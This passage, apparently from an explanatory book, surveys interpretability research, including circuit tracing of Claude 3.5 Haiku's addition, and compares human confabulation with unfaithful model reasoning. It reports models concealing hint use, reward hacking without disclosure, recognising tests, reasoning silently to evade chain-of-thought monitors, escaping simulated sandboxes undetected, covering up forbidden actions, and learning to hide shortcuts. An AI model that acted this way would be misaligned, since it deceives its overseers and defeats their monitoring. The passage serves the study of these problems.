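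Part of the measured effect may also come from the scoring method or from the training data merely being unusual. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore result only from unusual training data. That would hardly explain the rates of 20% in GPT-4o or 50% in GPT-4.1, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

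Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also differ widely in what they do wrong. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which measured eight harmful behaviours, including deception and discrimination, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. They regard the cause as still contested, because each explanation is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody can properly test one against another.

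### What the explanations can predict

An explanation found after the event is more convincing if it helps predict the next case. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any fine-tuning. From this they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Their method predicts where a known effect will appear, but it would not have revealed in 2024 that the effect existed.

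Evidence was weaker for the persona account's prediction about where the bad characters come from. If they come from text in the model's original training data, training on more of that text should bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The difference may be due to the question-and-answer form or to the machine's phrasing, but the experiment could not separate the two.

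## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of how one of their chatbots, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out that 36 + 59 = 95. Haiku learned to add while learning to predict text, without anyone programming it to. The sum is a good test of Boiten's claim that a large network has no internal structure related to what it does, because people know what adding involves and can judge whether a supposed part of the calculation makes sense. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to Haiku's other abilities, such as rhyming and recalling facts.

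### Why single units are hard to read

Noting what activates each unit often fails to explain a language model, because one unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*. The network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several units and uses each unit for several concepts.

Suppose a layer has four units, and each concept switches on a different pair of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each unit takes part in three of them. Unit 1 might be active for cats, for tax law and for the colour red. An engineer who looked only at unit 1 could not tell which of the three was present, but she could tell from the active pair. If all four units are active, however, she cannot tell whether the pairs are 1–2 and 3–4 or 1–3 and 2–4, so the scheme works only if few concepts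 occur at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the concepts. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activity h of a layer as a sum of features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity across the units, scaled to length one, and each a is the strength of that pattern at the moment. There are usually far more features than units. Training minimises

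‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

where ĥ is the reconstructed activity. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, so most of the a's end up at zero. In the four-unit layer, the ideal result would be six features, one for each pair. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, as OpenAI's team did with the toxic persona.

### A readable stand-in for the network

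A list of features does not show how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity at one point in the network. A transcoder takes the input to a layer and reproduces the output of the layer's units, so it can take their place. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer:

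ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k, Dₖₗ holds the weights for their contributions to layer l, and ŷₗ approximates that layer's real output. Training again penalises approximation errors and active features. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

The result is a *replacement model*, a copy of the network in which features replace the units. The copy is not very accurate. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement model built with the best transcoder predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.

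Researchers can make the copy match Haiku exactly on any single prompt. They add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the copy's activity and the original's. They also give the copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, and hold them fixed. The copy then gives Haiku's output, but only because the error terms supply whatever it fails to reproduce. Nobody can interpret an error term, though its size does show how much the explanation leaves out.

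### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, a feature with activity a contributes a · w to the next feature, where w is the weight of the connection between them. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, and it becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues draw each contribution as an arrow, which gives an *attribution graph* running from the words of the prompt to the answer.

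Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program deletes the features and arrows that matter least to the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

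### Two routes to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". The researchers plotted each feature's activity across two-digit sums to find out what the feature represented. A feature that responds to the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid.

The graph for this prompt has two main routes. One fixes the last digit. Early features register that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Together they activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and this in turn favours answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues compare such features to entries in a lookup table. The other route estimates the size of the answer. It starts from features for "about 30" and "about 59" and leads to one for sums of about 92. (The technical graph splits this route into a rough and a more precise version.)

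The two routes determine the answer only when combined. Of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

There is a mathematical reason for the lookup entries. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every pair of digits that adds up to 5, directly from the digits. Its total input is one number for the first digit, plus one for the second, plus a constant. Write T(1,4) for the total when the digits are 1 and 4. Then

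T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4)

because both sides add up the same pieces. If the feature is active whenever its total is above zero, and it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs a step in between, and the lookup features provide one. But the same argument applies to the transcoder, so finding this step in the graph does not yet prove that Haiku has it. Better support comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the units of other models directly. As Ameisen and colleagues report, they too found several rough rules working in parallel, some for size and some for remainders.

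### Interfering with the sum

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also holds for Haiku by changing groups of features inside Haiku. They set a group's activity to the negative of its normal value rather than to zero.

| Reversed features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| "The number ends in 6" | 98 |
| "The number ends in 9" | 91 |
| "A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" | Spread over a range of about five numbers |
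| "The sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing a last-digit feature suppressed everything further along the last-digit route but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. When the features for size were reversed instead, the estimate was suppressed and the last-digit route mostly survived. Haiku's estimate therefore hardly depended on the last-digit route. In the method children learn at school, the size of the answer does depend on the last digits, because 3 and 5 make only eight tens and the ninth is carried from 6 + 9.

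The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the 9 in front of it would stay. It was less useful for predicting the new digit. The answer 98 looks as if Haiku had added 9 to itself, which makes 18 and so ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

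Some of these tests could hardly have failed, because the researchers hold the network's activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Another of their experiments tested a more specific prediction than the addition experiments did. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph contains features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

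### The method Haiku describes

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this may be because Haiku learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. In Phillips and colleagues' terms, Haiku's decision was accurate but its explanation was not. The explanation described a valid way to add the numbers, so only Haiku's internal activity showed that it had used a different one.

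### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The graphs also omit part of the mechanism by design, because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. A graph can show that information about the 36 reached the equals sign, but not why it went there. A later extension of the method traces some of the missing mechanism.

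Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words also took a person a few hours in 2025. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would keep one tester busy for about a year and a half, and she might learn little from three quarters of the graphs. AI agents can now do some of this work, so the time required is probably a less lasting obstacle than the share of prompts that yield little.

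Another problem is that the explanation depends on the replacement model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. Suppose such a network computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer feature can contribute to both layers, so the transcoder can produce B and C directly from A. The outputs are correct, but the step from B to C is missing from the graph. The penalty on active features can favour this shortcut. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

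### Several explanations for one network

The same difficulty arises without transcoders, as it did when several circuits fitted the same small logic-gate network. In statistical terms, the explanation is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data fit more than one answer.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) think this helps explain why the field is prone to false discoveries. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scientists had deliberately left out a correction for the number of spots tested. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, applying it to 10,000 spots will produce about 500 false alarms.

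Sparse autoencoders, and even experiments that intervene in a network, have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Saliency maps did the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled an image classifier's weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. The account of Haiku's sum has passed one such test, because it predicted the effects of the interventions better than the schoolbook method would have. But an account that divides the computation among features differently might predict them equally well.

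### Google DeepMind gives up on the complete account

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found the results disappointing. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than classifiers built on raw activity, but they mostly did not. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget something also went poorly.

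The team still considers sparse autoencoders good at finding things that nobody was looking for, but researchers who already know what they want to find do better to collect examples of it. When Anthropic wanted to stop a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from recognising that it was being tested, the best tool was a single direction in the network's activity, calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

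The team gives several reasons why a complete account remains far off. The reconstruction errors of these tools show no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts partly compensate, so the experiment gives no clear result. Today's systems also write long chains of reasoning and use other software, which is much harder to trace than how a model predicts the next word after an equals sign. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges a method by whether it solves that problem. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

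### Translating activity into text

Other tools describe a network's activity in words instead of a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder also learns to reconstruct activations, but it uses a list of features instead of text.

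The training does not require the text to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with independent methods. Anthropic has used the tool in audits, where it revealed that a model believed it was being tested but had not said so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words, and that the first copy may invent thoughts the model never had. A description of Haiku halfway through its sum might correctly mention an answer near 92, but a reader could not tell how Haiku had arrived at it.

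The *Jacobian lens* depends less on a writer's imagination. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later. Averaging the slopes over many positions in many texts gives each layer one fixed formula for converting its activity into a list of words. Some positions have very noisy slopes that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activity into clusters, calculate the slopes for each cluster and largely discard the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still needs a filter for stray words.

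### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic, which had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, changed direction a year after Google DeepMind did. For most of its existence, Anthropic's interpretability team had tried to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text has gone better.

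The other reasons concern the models. Developers have relied on reading a model's output, including its written reasoning, to notice problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what was happening inside the model at the time, and cannot wait for a theory of the whole network. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new text tools, though Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

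### Those who still want the whole explanation

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher disagrees with the two laboratories and argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The researcher says that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that they might never have started if they had only considered plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

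*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach judges methods that look inside a network by the same practical results as methods that use only inputs and outputs, even though the former take more effort. Researchers then keep the methods that improve those results, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. This seems a fair description of what happened to sparse autoencoders. It matters most to people who need assurance that a network will *not* do something, because a tool's success on a past problem doesn't provide that assurance.

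Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the research company Goodfire, was among those who first described superposition, and he now thinks they misread the evidence. In his view, most units that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one function and then took on related ones. For example, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the unit meaningless.

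In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found at most about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable. With better tools, he and his colleagues now estimate that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, roughly 90% of units have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. They count a unit's positive and negative responses separately. If this holds up, researchers can study the network directly, without a replacement model and its error terms. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak responses get.

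The blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The blogger also recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people foresee bad behaviour in new situations. A label that fits a unit on ordinary text may not fit on the unusual input an attacker would choose. Even if every label is right, somebody still has to explain how millions of units work together.

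### What is left of Boiten's premise

Boiten's claim that large networks lack meaningful internal structure is wrong for this sum. Haiku has parts that stand for last digits and approximate sizes, they combine in a way that makes arithmetical sense, and changing one alters the expected part of the answer. The evidence no longer comes from a single company, since researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have worked together on replicating and extending the method. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath agree with Boiten that a network's mechanisms emerge without anybody programming them, and conclude that people should study networks as biologists study organisms.

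A narrower version of his argument survives, because engineers cannot yet use the structure found in Haiku to vouch for the whole network. The programmer in his example can verify a sorting routine once and then rely on it in any program, but nobody can yet do this with Haiku's last-digit route. The graph covers one prompt and includes error terms that nobody can interpret and that might matter for the next sum. For about three quarters of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, the graphs gave even less insight.

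## How people and language models explain their own choices

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used. Psychologists have shown, without examining anyone's brain, that people also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. If a loan officer's reasons are no more reliable than a chatbot's, it is not obvious why a refused applicant should get a truer explanation from a bank's neural network than from the officer.

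### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid one across the table and sometimes asked the person to explain their choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected.

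Johansson and colleagues left out two participants who had seen through the trick. The other 118 faced 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. In an interview afterwards, participants who thought something had been odd could pick out any pictures they suspected. Even counting these, the 118 participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but they missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson told the BPS Digest, the British Psychological Society's news service, that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed swaps and kept quiet.

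The reasons people gave for the swapped faces were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for the faces they had chosen. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he made his choice because he liked dark hair, which cannot have been his reason. Others mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they still remembered something about their original choice. Many answers were too general to fit one face better than the other.

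The confidence and detail of a reason are therefore poor evidence that it is true. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that people normally confabulate (make up reasons in good faith) and that truthful reports are what need proof. Their experiment cannot settle this, because nobody knows what caused the original choices. The stakes were also low, and the researchers have no doubt that most people would have noticed the swaps if asked to look for them. Later experiments have found the effect in choices well beyond faces. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss such changes even when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

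### Four identical pairs of stockings

To find out whether a stated reason is true, an experimenter has to know the real cause. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). Most shoppers credited the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

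Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their choices, so they explain them using a theory of what would plausibly cause them. In several experiments, outsiders given only a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. If participants could observe the causes directly, their explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

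Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants saw only one version of each experiment and could not know what would have happened in another. They thought psychologists should ask when, rather than whether, people have access to their own thinking. In the stocking experiment, for example, about 25% of shoppers would have chosen each pair if position had no effect. The two pairs on the right got 6 and 15 percentage points more than that, so position may have changed the choice of as few as 21% of the shoppers. The rest may have been right to deny its influence, although they were wrong about the knit.

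Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are attending to if they think aloud while solving a problem, but must reconstruct their reasons if asked for them afterwards. Skilled questioning can help them do this. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with an interviewer who helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants then noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without the interview.

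In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies. But nobody was running an experimental programme to continue that research, and they offered the face experiment as a start.

### Hints that the models did not mention

Researchers can run a cleaner version of the stocking experiment on a language model. They can ask the same model the same question with and without the influence, and the second run has no memory of the first. This answers much of Smith and Miller's objection, because the comparison is no longer between different people.

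In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put several solved examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged the examples' options so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for the new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote out reasoning that led to it. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of answers that this or a similar influence had biased, and only one mentioned the influence.

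Those models wrote out their reasoning because the researchers asked them to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test had four steps:

1. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
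2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. There were six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured (D), or a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They counted how often the chain of thought in those cases said that the model had used the hint.

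Some models would have switched anyway, since their answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues estimated how often from the switches to answers that nobody had hinted at. Let p be the share of runs that switch to the hinted answer and q the share that switch to one of the other n − 2 options. The share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is then about

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p).

For example, with four options, p = 30% and q = 6%, α is 0.9, so one switch in ten happened by chance. The researchers divided the measured rate by α so that these switches did not count against the model.

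On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models did not leave it out to be brief. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further reinforcement learning made Claude mention them more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on deliberately flawed tasks that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases, and they sometimes made up an argument for the wrong answer.

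| Experiment | What the researchers controlled | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Position in the row | Shoppers who mentioned it | None of 52 |
| Faces | Which picture the person received | Swaps noticed at the time | 13% |
| Answer order and similar influences | Material placed around the question | Explanations that mentioned it | 1 of 426 |
| Hints | A pointer to one answer | Switched answers whose reasoning mentioned using it | 25% (Claude), 39% (R1) |

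The table does not show that reasoning models explain themselves better than people. The face experiment measures whether someone notices a false premise, while the hint experiment measures whether an explanation names a known cause. The stocking experiment is the closest human equivalent of the hint experiment, but a stocking's position in a row is much easier to overlook than a sentence that gives away the answer. A person who copied the answer from such a sentence would almost certainly know she had done so, though she might not admit it.

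People and models can also explain a choice after the fact with reasons that fit whatever was chosen. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) studied games in which a model is supposed to have made a secret choice. If the choice was written into the model's context beforehand, the model gave it about 99.9% probability when asked later. If no choice had been written, the researchers picked one of the model's possible answers at random and continued from there. The model's later preference followed that answer in about 99% of the continuations, and so did its explanation. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model reported that reason. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether the model is reporting an earlier reason or producing one to fit the answer.

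A model is also more likely to keep an answer that appears to be its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that could see its first answer tended to stick to it. This bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model. In that condition, the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference.

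### A word that the model had not chosen

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a test similar to the card trick on a chatbot. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, but wrote the reply, "bread", himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. In other runs, he added the activity pattern that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity just before the reply. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for it.

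The text was the same in both cases and only the earlier internal activity differed, so the model's answer depended partly on that activity and not just on whether the word looked odd. The first result alone would be weak evidence for this, because anyone can see that "bread" has nothing to do with a painting. Johansson's participants accepted the wrong face without anyone altering their brain activity, though both faces were plausible choices and "bread" was not a plausible answer.

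In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept's activity pattern to the model's own activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best injection strength and layer, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs without an injection, it never reported one. Sometimes it reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those runs it cannot have inferred the concept from its own text.

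These are signs that models have real but unreliable access to their internal states, which a theory learned from human writing could not provide. This access is still far from enough to explain a decision dependably. Lindsey planted one strong, simple concept and asked about it directly, whereas a decision to refuse a loan may depend on many weak influences that nobody thinks to ask about. He also found that models added details he could not confirm, such as how the supposed thought felt.

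### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves things out. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* treats one as fully faithful only if it includes every significant part of the model's reasoning. During one training run in 2025, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of another model that was writing code. GPT-4o caught cheating much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended such monitoring alongside other methods but warned that it might not last.

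Monitoring a model's chain of thought may work partly because some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished between a chain of thought that rationalises an answer and one that the model needs to compute the answer. The hints in Chen's experiment required hardly any computation, so the model could easily leave them out of its written reasoning. A model would find it harder to hide a long plan to break into a computer.

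That protection depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Safety researchers had already noticed in September that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing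 its work*.

Models are also getting better at leaving things out on request. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. By December, AISI found that recent models could omit a specified subject more reliably than earlier ones, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models omit things unprompted. The March result may also have been too reassuring. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

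At OpenAI, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes. The ability to reason without writing improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its first stage of training. They measure this by *perplexity*,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words (strictly, word pieces) in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Some changes to a network's design help as well. Control over the chain of thought can increase with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy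 a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models become more capable. Since lower perplexity is what developers aim for in the first stage, they cannot easily avoid this.

Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute for also reading its reasoning. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of simulated closed environments while a monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try 64% of the time. Of the attempts it did make, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, ifeng reported. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

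Developers can also make explanations worse by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair count, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

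A loan officer who was punished for writing "bad postcode" in the file, but not for refusing people because of it, might likewise learn to keep refusing them without recording the reason. In the model's case, though, Google could show that the penalty caused the omission by comparing two training runs.

Training might also push the other way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its output Y, as measured by the mutual information

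I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The mutual information is the difference between them. If a model is equally likely to write safe or unsafe code, the mutual information is one bit when the reasoning always makes clear which it will write, and zero when the reasoning gives no clue. The method made models easier to monitor in three cases where earlier training had degraded their reasoning, which helps a monitor predict what a model will do. But a rationalisation that always matches the output would also score one bit, so a high score does not prove that the reasoning gives the true cause.

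### People and NIST's four principles

Knowing how well people explain their own judgements helps in deciding how much to demand of machines. Phillips and colleagues at NIST reviewed the psychology of these explanations, leaving out explanations of outside events, and compared it with their four principles.

People can explain their decisions, but doing so can make those decisions worse. As someone becomes an expert, more of the work becomes automatic and harder to put into words. For example, people are poor at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but they can judge better when tested indirectly. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Rudin disputes for machines.

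Phillips and colleagues tested whether human explanations are meaningful by looking at forensic scientists, who explain evidence to juries. Research found most types of their reports misleading or easy to misunderstand. This is worrying because forensic scientists have training, time and a duty to be clear.

People do worst on explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues cite the experiments on choice blindness, and others in which people wrongly reported which facial features they used to recognise someone. They also mention that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to ten seconds before the person is aware of it. But in the best-known experiment, by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues in 2008, brain scans predicted which of two buttons a person would press only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The early activity may have been a slight leaning rather than a decision.

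People do better on knowledge limits. They are bad at estimating how well they perform relative to others, but they often know when they have made a mistake, and their confidence in a particular judgement predicts better than chance whether it is correct. An eyewitness's confidence predicts her accuracy if nobody has influenced her and little time has passed.

Phillips and colleagues offer these results as a benchmark but do not say whether machines should have to beat it. Some of the evidence comes from quick judgements about faces in a laboratory, which differ from the decision of a judge who spends a week writing an opinion. But even a careful written justification may give reasons that the judge thought of after deciding.

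### A double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that people demand more openness from algorithms than they could get from human decision-makers, partly because they overestimate how transparent people are. When someone justifies a decision, others accept an account of her beliefs and aims without asking which neurons fired. Zerilli and his colleagues think an explanation of an algorithm's decision should normally take the same form, and that rules requiring an account of its inner workings may demand more than is necessary or helpful.

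Such an explanation takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, because it treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, someone might explain the lending network's decision by saying that the system aims to lend to people who will repay and takes a high default rate in the postcode as a sign that the applicant won't. Someone taking the *design stance* would instead explain how units A and B are supposed to work, and someone taking the *physical stance* would describe the electronics.

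Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations do call for a higher standard for algorithms, and worked out what this means for automated transport.

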